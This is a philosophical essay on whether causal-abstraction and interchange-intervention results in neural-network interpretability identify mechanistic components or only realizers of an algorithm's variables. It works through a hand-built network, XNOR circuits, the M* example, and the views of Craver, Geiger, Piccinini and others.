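The revised test keeps the three experiments and adds a matching condition. The activity that experimenters produce in a part must be of the same kind as the activity that occurs when the whole is working, and the two must overlap in range. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation of ALML can kill the neuron, but brushing cannot. Without the matching condition, an experimenter could combine the first two results and wrongly conclude that the firing is a causal step between the brushing and the neuron's death.

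Neural networks suit this test unusually well. A run has an exact beginning and end, and researchers can set and record everything in between. Interchange interventions, unlike setting h1 to 40, also tend to meet the matching condition automatically, because they copy values that have occurred on real inputs.

The revision also brings the philosophy close to the methods that researchers use on networks. Craver and colleagues describe componency as a kind of causal mediation, in which a cause exerts some or all of its effect through an intermediate step. Geiger and colleagues note that mediation analysis already uses interchange interventions to calculate direct and indirect effects. If being a component just means being a causal intermediary of this kind, researchers who run successful interchange interventions are testing for components.

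The revised test also no longer requires a researcher to show beforehand that X is a part of some object S. This helps with trained networks, where B1 corresponds to directions spread across a layer. Craver and colleagues point out that some mechanisms, such as the erosion of a riverbank, do not belong to any single object with a clear boundary, so lacking a boundary does not disqualify the matched directions. The test still presupposes an entity with an activity of its own, though, and it is less clear that a direction counts as one.

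The test is meant only as a sufficient condition, and it misses some components. Both kidneys normally help regulate the concentration of a person's blood, but if one is removed, the other takes over and regulation continues. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle between the pedals. Removing the bracket stops the bicycle, but no rider can drive the bicycle by changing the bracket, and pedalling does not change it.

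A network's weights are like the bracket. They stay the same on every input, so an interchange intervention on a weight would replace a number with itself. If a network had a backup for the first pair, swapping the pair's values might also change nothing, even though the network normally used the pair. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the units are not components.

### Objections to the revised view

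The critics of the original criterion also reject the revision. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that it turns componency into ordinary causation. Tapping the worm changes the input to the response, but changing how inputs lead to outputs would require something like rewiring the worm's brain. Likewise, changing a network's input doesn't change its overall function, which would require new weights. So the revised test never manipulates the whole and only identifies causes between an input and an output.

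This objection matters if being a component has to be a different relation from causation, but it matters less for deciding whether the matched units are parts. When the pair takes the value (1, 0), that event is a stage in a run of the network, and a stage is part of the run even if researchers identify it by tracing causes.

Baumgartner and Casini also object that the revised test cannot show that something is not a component. They are right, because the test gives only a sufficient condition. In 2007 Craver used his original criterion to argue that changes in blood flow are not components of the mechanism for a mental task, because preventing them would not stop a person from performing the task. A mechanist cannot use the revised test in this way to conclude that the units a match leaves out are not components. The match with the XNOR circuit, for example, leaves out the second hidden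 layer, although that layer lies on every route from the inputs to the answer.

Their most technical objection is that "causally between" is ambiguous. It could mean that a path of causal arrows runs from the input through the part to the output, but then two of the three experiments would be enough and the matching condition would have no purpose. It could also include standing conditions such as the bracket. But gravity and road friction also affect how pedalling moves a bicycle, and they would then count as components too, because the revision no longer requires components to be parts of the bicycle.

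"Causally between" could also mean that influence sometimes passes from the input through the part to the output. Baumgartner and Casini show that a part can pass the revised test without meeting this condition. In their example, the input affects the part in only one background setting, and the part affects the output in only two others. If an experimenter happens to run each experiment in a setting where the effect it tests for occurs, the part will pass them all, with matching values, even though influence never passes from the input through the part to the output.

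Interchange interventions have the same problem, because the source and the base are often different settings. A state could respond to the input in the source run and affect the output in the base run without doing both in any single run. This is one way a variable could pass the test even though the network does not use it.

The hand-built network has no such defect. If a researcher starts from (0, 0, 0, 0) and changes only x1 to 1, the pair changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the output rises to 0.01. If the researcher then restores the pair to (0, 0) and leaves x1 at 1, the output returns to 0, because x1 affects the output only through the pair.

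Baumgartner and Casini defend a different account, which they call No De-Coupling. On this account, the components are the members of a smallest set of parts such that every cause that changes the overall activity also changes at least one part in the set. This must remain true however many further causes researchers consider.

By this standard, h1 and h2 are components of the pair's activity of registering a difference. Whether the pair's values are equal can't change unless h1 or h2 changes, and both units are needed because a researcher can make the values unequal by changing either one alone. On this account, both kidneys are components and the bracket is not, so a network's weights presumably aren't either. But the account requires the whole activity to supervene on its components. Since realization also involves supervenience, accepting the account makes it harder to distinguish realization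 from the relation between a mechanism and its parts.

Another worry is that the revision abolishes levels altogether. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* (*Análisis Filosófico*), starts from the claim that the worm's response is a chain of activities such as the firing of neurons. Each firing is itself a mechanism with an input and an output, so by the same reasoning it can be replaced with a chain of molecular events. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single chain of the most basic events, provided there is a most basic level. "Neuron firing" and "backing up" would then only be labels that make stretches of this chain easier to think about. Kistler finds this result paradoxical for philosophers who believe in mechanisms. It also fits badly with scientific practice, since biologists touch whole worms and record from whole neurons.

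Craver and colleagues anticipated the charge and reply that levels remain, because the whole process is at a higher level than each of the activities that make it up. Şerban (2026) is not persuaded, and argues in *Rethinking interlevel experiments* that the revision reduces componency to causal mediation. Şerban examines classic experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, and concludes that they establish mediation without needing any further relation. Şerban also argues that appeals to levels cannot restore that relation once "component" means "causally between". Şerban does not think this discredits mechanistic research, which on this view explains things by tracing complicated causal structures.

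At the most basic level, anyone can describe the hand-built network as a flat causal model of its 13 variables, without pairing any of them. But grouping h1 with h2 is more than a convenient label, because once a researcher has chosen an algorithm to test, experiments can show that some groupings are wrong. If the researcher matches B1 with h1 and h3 instead, and swaps those two units together, the network agrees with the circuit on only 146 of the 256 combinations of base and source (57%), compared with 100% for h1 and h2.

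Kistler proposes a repair that keeps the three experiments but ties every intervention and measurement to a definite level. For example, a hair touches the whole head, while an electrode records from one neuron. Researchers first use such experiments to establish causal links. They then use where and when each activity occurs to determine which activities are parts of which. This seems to be the best version of the mechanist view for networks. Swapping values shows that h1 and the pair both lie between the inputs and the answer. To conclude that h1 is at a lower level than the pair, we also need the fact that h1 is one of the pair's two units.

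### Mechanist readings of neural networks

Philosophers have begun to apply the mechanist account directly to networks. Kästner and Crook argued in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability ultimately seeks what philosophers call mechanistic explanations, which show how something arises from organized causal interactions among parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues agree in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), and add that when mechanisms are nested, no single level is uniquely the mechanistic one. If so, a description of the network in terms of pairs of units can be just as mechanistic as one in terms of single units.

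Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to break activations down into simpler features, and a feature can split into several finer ones when the settings change. Williams and colleagues do not regard this as a failure. They would judge each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they mention causal abstraction as a recent development in this spirit. Their pluralism makes it easier to call the pair a component, but it also weakens that claim. If several decompositions are equally good for different purposes, a successful match does not show that the network divides into parts only in that way.

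*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a stricter standard by defining the field as a search for explanations that are, among other things, "ontic", rather than ones that aid understanding through idealizations that may not correspond to reality. By that standard, it matters a great deal whether the matched variables pick out real parts.

*Mechanistic?* (2024) traces the field's name to causal mechanisms and holds that causal abstractions can serve as mechanistic interpretations, because a simpler causal model can be faithful to the full one. This supports the component reading less than it may seem to, because the "mechanisms" of a causal model are often just its rules, and a model can have rules whether or not its variables correspond to parts.

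In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Cao and Yamins argue more fully that an abstract model can describe a mechanism. They ask whether artificial neural networks can explain how the primate brain processes visual input. They start from David Kaplan and Craver's 2011 condition that a model explains only if its variables correspond to identifiable components, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and if the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations among the components.

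An artificial network leaves out most of a brain's biology, which might seem to violate this condition. Cao and Yamins reply that experimental neuroscientists leave out much of the same detail when, for example, they record average firing rates or describe a neuron as a unit that adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum.

To keep abstraction from going too far, they require a model to be "runnable", meaning that it retains enough of the causal structure to reproduce the behaviour. They also require researchers to map the model to a brain by the same principles used to map one animal's brain to another's. They conclude that some artificial networks meet these conditions and are reasonably good mechanistic models.

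Cao and Yamins treat the network as the model and the brain as the mechanism, whereas in causal abstraction the algorithm is the model and the network is the mechanism. Much of their argument still applies. The XNOR circuit is runnable, since its three gates give the right answer on all 16 inputs. Its variables correspond to identifiable units, and its arrows to causal relations between those units. The circuit does not record which of two unequal objects has the larger number, but this omission is no worse than a firing-rate model's omission of the channels in a neuron's membrane.

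The mapping requirement is harder to transfer because neuroscientists can use comparisons between animals to decide what counts as a fair mapping, while a researcher with a single trained network cannot. Comparisons between networks trained from different starting weights might provide a similar standard.

### Testing single units

The hand-built network shows which of these claims apply to one unit and which apply only to the pair. Unit h1 passes the revised test by itself. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), h1 takes the value 1, and silencing it makes the answer wrong. On (0, 0, 0, 0), setting h1 to 1 raises the output to 0.01. The value is the same in all these experiments, so they also meet the matching condition.

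On (0, 1, 0, 0), however, silencing h1 has no effect because the unit is already at 0. Unit h2 responds to the difference, and the output stays at 0.01. A researcher who tried only this input might conclude that h1 is irrelevant. Across all 16 inputs, silencing h1 produces four wrong answers, silencing h2 produces four others, and silencing both produces all eight errors.

Unlike a kidney, neither unit can take over from the other. The choice of inputs also matters, because Craver and colleagues developed their account for particular events and left its extension to types of mechanism for later work. So h1 can be a component of what happens on (1, 0, 0, 0) without contributing to the answer on (0, 1, 0, 0).

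Copying a single unit can also break the match with the algorithm. Suppose a researcher copies the value of h1 from the run on (1, 0, 0, 0) into the run on (0, 1, 0, 0). The pair now holds (1, 1), a state that no input produces. The network responds as it would to an unusually large difference, with p = 2, q = 0 and an output of 0.02, so its answer is "different". But the translation from the network to the circuit treats equal activations as B1 = 1. B2 is also 1, so the circuit's answer is "same".

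This mismatch is not good evidence against the pair being a component. The state (1, 1) never occurs when the network works normally, so an experiment that produces it fails the matching condition for the pair. Geiger and colleagues' formal theory makes a similar allowance. It lets the translation be undefined for some network states, and its constructive abstractions cover only interventions constrained by what happens on real inputs. A researcher could also change the translation so that B1 is 1 only when both units are at 0. The new translation gives the same values on every real input and also agrees with the network on (1, 1).

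The failed copy does show that the circuit matches the pair only as a whole. The circuit has no variable for h1, so a perfect score for swapping the pair doesn't show what either unit does by itself. Researchers need the tests on single units to find that out.

Together, the tests confirm that h1 is a component of the pair's activity of registering a difference, and that the pair is a component of the network's comparison of the two relations. Neither result makes h1 or the pair a component of B1.

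## The case that the match shows only realization

A researcher can inhibit the hidden pair, excite it and record from it without having heard of the XNOR circuit. These experiments on the network alone support the claim that the pair is a component. A successful match adds a comparison between the network and an algorithm. One can argue that this comparison shows only that states of the network realize the algorithm's variables, and that whatever researchers learn about components comes from the experiments on the network.

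Nobody seems to have defended this position for artificial neural networks. Its premises come from Craver's account of levels, from philosophical work on computation in brains and computers, and from the formal definitions of causal abstraction.

### One system, two descriptions

The translation τ maps each state of the whole network to a state of the whole algorithm. In the hand-built network, it takes 13 activations and returns the values of the circuit's seven variables. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), for example, the activations include h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and the variables include B1 = 0. Both sets of values describe the same run of the same system, so the second does not describe a larger whole that contains what the first describes, as a heart contains its valves.

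The translation also guarantees the dependence that philosophers look for in realization. Because τ is a function, the same activations always give the same result, so the algorithm's state can't change unless the network's state does. This holds for any translation, and no experiment is needed to establish it. A mechanism doesn't depend on any one of its components in this way, because it can change while that component stays the same.

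Ordinary computers raise the same issue. In *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*, Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir consider a logic gate in which any voltage from 0 to 5 volts counts as the digit 0 and any from 5 to 10 counts as 1. The voltages implement the digits but are not parts of them. Implementation maps one set of states to another, whereas a mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a whole.

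Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as an account of implementing an algorithm. Craver treats implementation as realization in his discussion of Marr's levels. If he is right, causal abstraction is a theory of realization, not of parts.

### One intervention, described twice

In causal abstraction, matched interventions are the same act, described once in terms of activations and once in terms of the algorithm. Setting the hidden pair to (1, 0) does not cause B1 to be 0, because the translation already counts (1, 0) as B1 = 0. No experiment could show the first happening without the second. By contrast, when biologists stimulate a neuron and watch a worm reverse, they observe two separate events, and it is an open question whether the second will follow the first.

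Researchers do discover what happens next when they run the network and the circuit from the altered state and check that the two results agree. The network run shows how changing a part affects the whole network's answer, but this is the same kind of experiment as the biologist's, and a researcher could do it without the circuit. The circuit run shows how B1 affects C, which is an ordinary causal relation between two variables of one model. Comparing the runs shows that the two causal patterns correspond, but it isn't a further experiment in which someone changes a part of B1 and observes the effect on B1.

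### A definition without places

Craver's definition requires a component to be a spatiotemporal part of the whole. He also expects a mechanism's parts to have an organization, including spatial features such as location and shape, temporal features such as rate and duration, and patterns of activity such as feedback.

A causal model contains only variables and rules. The definition of constructive abstraction requires each algorithmic variable to have its own set of network variables, but the members of a set don't have to be neighbours or connected to each other. Someone could compute h1 on a chip in Oslo and h2 on a chip in Nairobi, and the match with the XNOR circuit would still be perfect. Geiger and colleagues write that implementation relates "two abstract objects, namely causal models". On their account, a physical object such as a brain has to be described as a causal model before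 anyone can claim that it implements an algorithm.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The arrows of a causal model show which variables depend on which, and that covers much of what Craver means by organization. He also counts a synapse as one component, even though it includes parts of two cells. Researchers usually know where each unit is in a network, so they can add the locations that the definition leaves out.

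They can't always do so after an alignment map has re-expressed the activations. In the AND network, V1 and V2 share both hidden units, so adding every unit's location to the model would not give the two variables separate locations.

### Computation in a hierarchy of mechanisms

The difference between implementing and containing also makes it hard to say where computations belong in a hierarchy of mechanisms. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir start from Piccinini's description of a computer, in which processors and memory units consist of registers and circuits, which consist of logic gates. Each step goes from a whole to its parts. But a register also has a physical implementation, so both the gates that make it up and the physical states that implement it seem to lie directly below it. The gates at the bottom have no smaller computational parts, so only their physical implementation lies below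 them, and the physical states that implement the digits they process are not parts of those digits.

Their main example is reinforcement learning, in which an animal or a program learns from rewards which actions to choose. A standard algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the reward each action brings. After each choice, it subtracts the estimate from the reward received and adds a fixed fraction of this error to the estimate. With an estimate of 4, a reward of 10 and a fraction of one half, the error is 6 and the new estimate is 7. A second procedure chooses the next action, usually favouring those with high estimates. The algorithm therefore divides into updating and choosing, and each divides further.

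Neuroscientists divide the brain's machinery for the same task into structures. One influential hypothesis is that the striatum, a region deep in the brain, estimates the rewards, and the neighbouring pallidum selects the action. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain supply the error. The task can therefore be described by two hierarchies, one of computations and one of brain structures.

Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir describe two ways to relate the computational and physical hierarchies. They may form a single hierarchy, in which each level contains both a computational property and the physical property that implements it, or they may remain separate and be connected by implementation. Scientific practice supports each picture to some extent. Researchers looked for the neural basis of the learning rate, the fraction in the example, before anyone had established where the brain computes the estimates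 that depend on it. This order would be strange if they were taking a mechanism apart level by level. But researchers also use findings about the brain to choose between algorithms. Reports of striatal neurons that represent the value of each action seemed to favour Q-learning over algorithms that adjust the probability of each action directly.

The realization-only view does not depend on which picture is right, because implementation is not a part-whole relation in either. Kuokkanen defends the combined hierarchy against charges that it undervalues computational explanation and does not easily account for computations that different physical systems can share. Even if this defence succeeds, putting a digit and its voltage on the same level doesn't make the voltage part of the digit.

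Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir discuss an experiment that closely resembles an interchange intervention. Tai and colleagues (2012) stimulated neurons in the striatum and found that this biased the animals' choices. They interpreted the stimulation as mimicking a change in the value of an action, so they also described a physical intervention in terms of an algorithm. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir infer that computational models do more than describe part of the causal structure, because Tai and colleagues already had the causal result and still used the model to interpret it.

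Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir write about brains and computers, and artificial networks complicate their account. A dopamine neuron is a physical thing, but h1 is a number that a chip computes, and the same network can run on many kinds of chip. By their standard, h1 is already a computational item. The chip's voltages implement h1, and h1 and h2 together realize B1, so there are two steps of realization between the voltages and B1. Each description has its own parts and wholes. The pair h1 and h2 is part of the network, and the gate that computes B1 is part of the circuit. This arrangement fits the separate hierarchies better, with the match linking them.

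### A perfect match with an idle gate

So far, the hand-built network gives the realization-only view little practical importance, because the pair that realizes B1 is also a plausible component. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit, M*, in which the two come apart. It has the same four inputs and three further variables:

- D1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4))
- C = D2

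D2 computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs, and C copies it. D1 computes whether the first two objects are equal, but no other variable uses its result.

The translation into the XNOR circuit leaves the inputs and C as they are and sets

- B1 = D1
- B2 = XNOR(D1, D2)

The translation works because applying XNOR twice with the same value cancels out: XNOR(x, XNOR(x, y)) = y. When M* runs normally, B2 therefore equals XNOR(A3, A4), as in the circuit. The translation is also invertible, since D2 = XNOR(B1, B2). Because C = D2, this gives the circuit's rule for C, which is C = XNOR(B1, B2). Translated this way, M* is exactly the XNOR circuit.

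D1 nevertheless fails as a component. All 16 answers stay correct if a researcher fixes it at 0, fixes it at 1, or removes the gate. D1 responds to the first two inputs, so it passes the half of the mechanist's test that involves running the whole circuit and recording the part. It fails the other half, because intervening on D1 alone never changes the output. Yet D1 always has the same value as B1, which is indispensable in the XNOR circuit.

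The table shows how both can be true. It starts from the input (0, 0, 0, 0) and changes D1 and D2 separately and together.

| Change to M* | D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip D1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flip D2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Because B2 records whether D1 and D2 agree, flipping D1 alone counts as flipping B1 and B2 together. XNOR gives the same result when both of its inputs flip, so the circuit correctly predicts that C will not change. To flip B1 and leave B2 alone, a researcher has to flip D1 and D2 together, and the answer changes because D2 changed.

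The full intervention that sets B1 to 0 is more elaborate. It has to hold D1 at 0 while B2 continues to equal XNOR(A3, A4) on every input. With D1 at 0, B2 is XNOR(0, D2), which is the opposite of D2. So D2 has to become the opposite of XNOR(A3, A4):

B1 := 0 corresponds to D1 := 0 and D2 := XOR(A3, A4)

where XOR returns 1 when its inputs differ. C then equals XOR(A3, A4), which is also what the XNOR circuit gives when B1 is 0. The text of the paper sets D1 to 1 at this step, but that value belongs to the intervention B1 := 1, for which D2 becomes XNOR(A3, A4).

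In the hand-built network, a researcher can set B1 to 0 by setting the pair to (1, 0), without changing any other rule. In M*, the researcher also has to give D2 a new rule that ignores the first two inputs. The longer treatment by Geiger and colleagues extends the theory to such operations, which change a model's rules instead of only fixing values. A biologist who stimulated one neuron and rewired another would have trouble persuading colleagues that the result showed what the first neuron does.

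The interchange scores differ just as sharply. If a researcher matches B1 with D1 and swaps only D1, the output never changes, so M* agrees with the circuit on 128 of the 256 base-source pairs, or 50%. The score is 100% if the researcher instead translates first, swaps B1, and translates back.

M* has much the same structure as the adding network from the 2021 paper on causal abstraction, in which the unit that holds the sum of the first two numbers has no effect on the output. Suppose an alignment map replaces the total, which determines the output, with the total minus the value of this idle unit. On the base (1, 2, 3), the idle unit holds 3 and the difference is 6 − 3 = 3. Replacing the idle unit's 3 with the 9 it holds on the source (4, 5, 6), then translating back, gives a total of 9 + 3 = 12, as the algorithm predicts. The idle unit now passes the interchange test, which it fails without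 the map.

Subtraction is not a rotation, but a rotation is enough if the network is changed slightly so that the first unit holds twice the sum. The three hidden units then hold (6, 3, 6) on the base and (18, 6, 15) on the source. Swapping only the component along the direction (1, −1, 1) changes the base run's values to (12, −3, 12), and the output is again 12. The same direction works for every base and source, though two of the three units in it have no effect on the output.

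### When the carrier is also a component

The mechanist has a good general reply to these arguments. Realization relates B1 to its carrier, the units whose joint state fixes B1's value. Componency relates that carrier to the network's task. Because the two relations hold between different pairs of things, evidence for one is not evidence against the other, and both hold in the hand-built network.

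When a constructive abstraction uses no prior translation, the match itself supports the second claim. In the XNOR circuit, changing B1 changes C, so if the match is exact, changing the pair from a state that counts as B1 = 1 to one that counts as B1 = 0 must change the network's answer. Changing the first input changes B1 in the circuit, so it must also change the pair in the network. The pair therefore lies causally between the inputs and the output, as the mechanist's revised test requires. This argument assumes that anything in that position is a component, which Baumgartner and Casini deny. But it counters the objection that comparing a network with an algorithm can never reveal parts.

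The argument fails for M* because it assumes that B1 has its own units, which a researcher can change without touching anything else. The value of B1 depends only on D1, and D1 does not affect the answer. A mechanist cannot fix this by enlarging the carrier to include D2. D1 and D2 together do lie between the inputs and the output, but only because of D2. By the same reasoning, Eric's arm and hair together would be a component of his pool shot, even though his hair contributes nothing to it.

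Geiger and colleagues accept M* as an implementation of the XNOR circuit in a minimal sense, but they don't identify a part that carries B1. They think of whatever represents "the first two are the same" in M* in terms of the operations that put the circuit into the state of representing this, and argue that it cannot simply be a set of points in the circuit's state space. An operation that someone could perform on a system is not a part of the system, so on this account of M* the mechanist has nothing to call a component.

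Even the claim that D1 realizes B1 depends on a weak definition of realization, which requires only that B1 cannot change unless D1 does. Craver notes that philosophers sometimes add further conditions. If a realizer must also have the effects that the realized property has in the algorithm, D1 doesn't qualify, because B1 affects C and D1 does not. On this stricter view, a perfect match after translation would not show that any single variable of M* realizes B1.

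The AND network lies between these cases. V1 has no units of its own, and setting it without changing V2 requires adjusting both h1 and h2. Unlike D1, however, each of these units affects the answer. The hidden layer is therefore a component of the network's computation, and V1 and V2 are two properties of it that a researcher can change independently. The match is evidence for two such properties, but not for two components. Showing that the layer is a component also requires checking how the output uses h1 and h2, because in the adding network a rotation produces a perfect match even though some of the units involved do nothing.

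## The case that causal abstraction is what implementing an algorithm consists in

A mechanist sees M* as a warning that a perfect match may correspond to no working part. Geiger, Harding and Icard, who devised M*, still count it as an implementation of the XNOR circuit. They hold that implementing an algorithm consists in matching it in this way, so the match is not evidence for some further fact about the system's parts.

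### No computation without abstraction

They start from the idea that a computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. Like James Woodward, they hold that explaining an outcome means finding what made a difference to it and being able to say what would have happened if that had been different. Suppose the hand-built network answers "same" to an input. The fact that B1 and B2 were both 1 explains the answer in this sense, because the answer would have been "different" if either had been 0.

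Labelling a system's states does not by itself support such answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. If someone labels its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, the labels match the sequence of a NOT gate that takes its own output as its next input. But if someone brought the rock to the first temperature in the evening, it might never reach the second. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) similarly distinguishes interpreting a system as computing from the system implementing a computation. Observers can attach different meanings to a hidden activation, but its effect on later activations is part of the network's organization regardless.

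Geiger and colleagues propose the principle "no computation without abstraction", echoing the philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". On this principle, a system implements a computation only if the computation is an abstraction of that system under translation. The translation must come from a permitted class, such as the linear functions, but they leave open which class.

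So far this is only a necessary condition, but Geiger and colleagues are inclined to treat it as sufficient too. If the match is exact, then for every possible change to the algorithm's variables, some operation on the network has the corresponding effect. These operations are also modular, so a researcher can change one variable and leave the others alone, or make two changes in either order. M* meets this standard, although setting B1 requires an odd change to the rule for D2. Geiger and colleagues find it hard to imagine what more a causal explanation could provide to someone who wants to explain one input-output mapping in one artifact at one time.

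They present this as a deliberately minimal notion, in the spirit of the philosopher David Chalmers, and do not claim that every true statement about implementation explains much. But Chalmers's account, the closest to theirs, includes a condition about parts that they dropped. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Chalmers requires an implementation to divide into separate physical components, one for each component of the computation. Constructive abstraction keeps something like this condition, because each variable gets its own set of network variables. Allowing a translation before the abstraction removes it. In M*, for example, B1 already has D1, and B2 depends on both D1 and D2, so the two overlap in D1.

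### What the matched states represent

Computational explanations usually mention what a system's states are about. Suppose a three-year-old solves the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. Anyone who explains this with the XNOR circuit seems to be saying that something in the child corresponds to B2 and means roughly "those two faces have the same expression". Geiger and colleagues take the meanings of the inputs and the output for granted and ask how a state in between could get its meaning. They use three conditions that Harding had summarized in 2023:

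- Information: the state carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the state can get the property wrong.

B2 meets all three. In ordinary runs it is 1 exactly when the faces match, and the gate for C uses its value. If both faces are smiling and someone sets B2 to 0, B2 misrepresents the faces, and the answer is wrong provided B1 is right.

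Geiger and colleagues suggest that a network's states get their content from the variable they match. In the hand-built network, the joint state of h3 and h4 is the vehicle for B2, meaning the physical state or pattern of states that carries B2's content.

The vehicle is harder to identify after a translation. If the alignment map is a rotation, no unit or group of units belongs to B2 alone. The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggested in 2007 that vehicles could be sets of points in the space of possible activations. With a rotation, for example, all the hidden vectors on one side of a dividing plane might count as "same". Even this does not work for M*, because the states with D1 = 1 fail the second condition. They carry information about the first two objects, but nothing in the circuit uses it.

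This is why Geiger and colleagues turn to operations on the circuit. When the first two inputs are equal, the operation for B1 = 1 would change nothing, because D1 and D2 already have the values it gives them, and in that sense the circuit already represents sameness. But the vehicle is then no longer a state that the rest of the circuit could respond to, and to say that M* represents sameness is to say only what would happen if someone intervened.

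Misrepresentation causes a different problem. Suppose h4 in the hand-built network is stuck at 0. If the third object is 0 and the fourth is 1, the second hidden pair then holds (0, 0), as it does for two equal objects, and the network gives the wrong answer on four of the 16 inputs. The faulty network agrees with the XNOR circuit on only 75% of interchange interventions, but it agrees on all of them with a variant circuit in which B2 is 0 only when A3 is 1 and A4 is 0. Strictly speaking, it implements the variant and makes no mistake in doing so, even though it seems natural to say that the pair misrepresents the two objects as the same.

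Geiger and colleagues accept this consequence. Anyone who calls the answer a mistake has to prefer the less accurate match. The researchers mention two possible reasons to prefer it, both from outside the theory of causal abstraction. The network might belong to a larger system that treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it, or the original algorithm might be simpler and so more useful for prediction.

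### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Many people will feel that M* does not really use the XNOR algorithm. If a child solved the task the way M* does, we might not want to say that the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements. Geiger and colleagues partly share this intuition, but they think it is about which explanations are good, not which algorithm a system implements.

Researchers see only a small sample of what a system does and want to know how it would behave in other cases. They may also want to predict what it will do after more training. Tasks are usually open-ended, so no list of test items fully defines them. For these reasons, researchers almost never want to explain a single fixed mapping from inputs to outputs.

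In Geiger and colleagues' example, a child who has passed the test with shapes and faces then sees shapes and arrows. If the child uses the XNOR algorithm and can tell "up" from "down", the only change needed is for the two directions to replace the two expressions as values of A3 and A4. B2 will then represent whether the arrows point the same way, and the rest of the algorithm will work as before. If the child fails, we would conclude that B2 had at best represented sameness within some narrower range of things, rather than sameness in general.

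They argue that an algorithm supports such predictions only if its vehicles are "native to how the system works", a condition that their definition of implementation does not include. If the vehicles are foreign to the system, there is little reason to expect a new input to put them into the right state. They also give a reason to expect native vehicles for simple algorithms, which is that people and neural networks both tend to learn solutions with short descriptions. The principles that describe a task compactly may therefore be the ones a good learner finds. Some experiments on language models suggest that locating an algorithm's variables helps predict behaviour on altered versions of a task.

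M* can also handle the arrows, however, if the child recodes "up" and "down" as 1 and 0 at the input, because it gives the same output as the XNOR circuit on all 16 inputs. The circuits differ when the new information arrives one step later. Suppose the child already has a separate way of telling whether two arrows agree, and it gives a verdict V of 1 or 0 for the second pair. In the XNOR circuit, V can replace B2, and the gate for C needs no change. M* has no variable that V could replace, so someone would have to change the rule for D2 to XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), V). A verdict about the first pair could replace D1, but it would have no effect there. So we can use the XNOR algorithm to predict correctly how easily a learner with the XNOR circuit could use an ability it already has, but the same prediction would be wrong for a learner with M*.

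### Whether "native" means "part"

The mechanist can fairly point out that this difference is about parts, since the XNOR circuit has a gate whose output is B2 and M* does not. If a match helps with prediction only when parts like this gate carry the algorithm's variables, then the match's explanatory value depends on those parts, which translation allows researchers to ignore.

But a native vehicle doesn't need units of its own. In the AND network, V1 and V2 share both hidden units, yet an earlier layer could raise V1 by 1 without affecting V2 by adding 0.94 to h1 and 0.34 to h2. The output unit can respond to the change because it adds up its inputs. The layers of a network already add fixed amounts to several units and take weighted sums of them, so a direction is native to a network in a way it would not be to a box of separate gates. Geiger and colleagues offer a similar partial justification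 for using linear maps, although they expect some networks to carry information in more complicated shapes.

"Native" therefore seems to require that the system's ordinary operations can write to the variable and read from it, which is more than a perfect match requires. This is a condition on the system's organization, which mechanists also care about, but it does not require a separate component for each variable.

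Geiger and colleagues treat it as a condition on useful explanations rather than part of the definition. Researchers can therefore establish what a network implements now without first knowing how it learned or how it will adapt. But the claim that the network implements an algorithm then implies little about inputs nobody has tried, which are often what people are asking about.

### Piccinini's computing mechanisms

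Gualtiero Piccinini defines computation in terms of a mechanism's parts and their functions. *Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini 2007) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that describes a system's spatiotemporal components, their functions and their organization, and shows that the system has its capacities because of them. A computing mechanism is a mechanism whose function is to produce output strings from input strings and possibly internal states, according to a general rule.

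Strings suit digital computers better than brains, and Piccinini's 2015 book uses a broader definition, quoted in *Review of Physical Computation*. On this definition, a physical computation is the manipulation of a "medium-independent vehicle" according to a rule, by a mechanism with functions. In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini explains that a vehicle is any physical variable whose values can enter a system, change within it and leave it. A vehicle in this sense does not have to represent anything. It is medium-independent if the rule depends only on differences between its values and not on what it is made of. The same addition could run on silicon chips or wooden levers, whereas digestion depends on particular chemicals.

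Like Geiger and colleagues, Piccinini does not define computation by what a system's states mean. He points out that a computer can alphabetize meaningless strings of letters. Both also want there to be a fact about which computations a system performs. They disagree about whether having the right causal pattern is enough for a system to perform a computation.

One of Piccinini's objections to mapping accounts is that, even with causal or counterfactual restrictions, they imply that everything computes something, because everything has some causal pattern. Geiger and colleagues' definition seems to count even a stomach as implementing a computation, as long as someone can write down a causal model of the stomach and a computation that abstracts from that model. This is a serious objection to a general theory of computation, but it matters less for the networks discussed here, because the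 dispute is over which algorithm a network implements, not whether it computes at all.

The faulty network is a better test. Piccinini says that a system miscomputes when it is computing a function but gives the wrong output for an input. On a purely causal account, a system that goes wrong is always computing some other function perfectly, as the network with h4 stuck at 0 perfectly implements the variant circuit. On Piccinini's account, the network has the function of comparing two relations and is failing to perform it, and no one has to argue that the XNOR circuit is simpler to reach that verdict. This seems a clear advantage to mechanists, and it is hard to deny, because people who build and use computers spend much of their effort preventing such failures.

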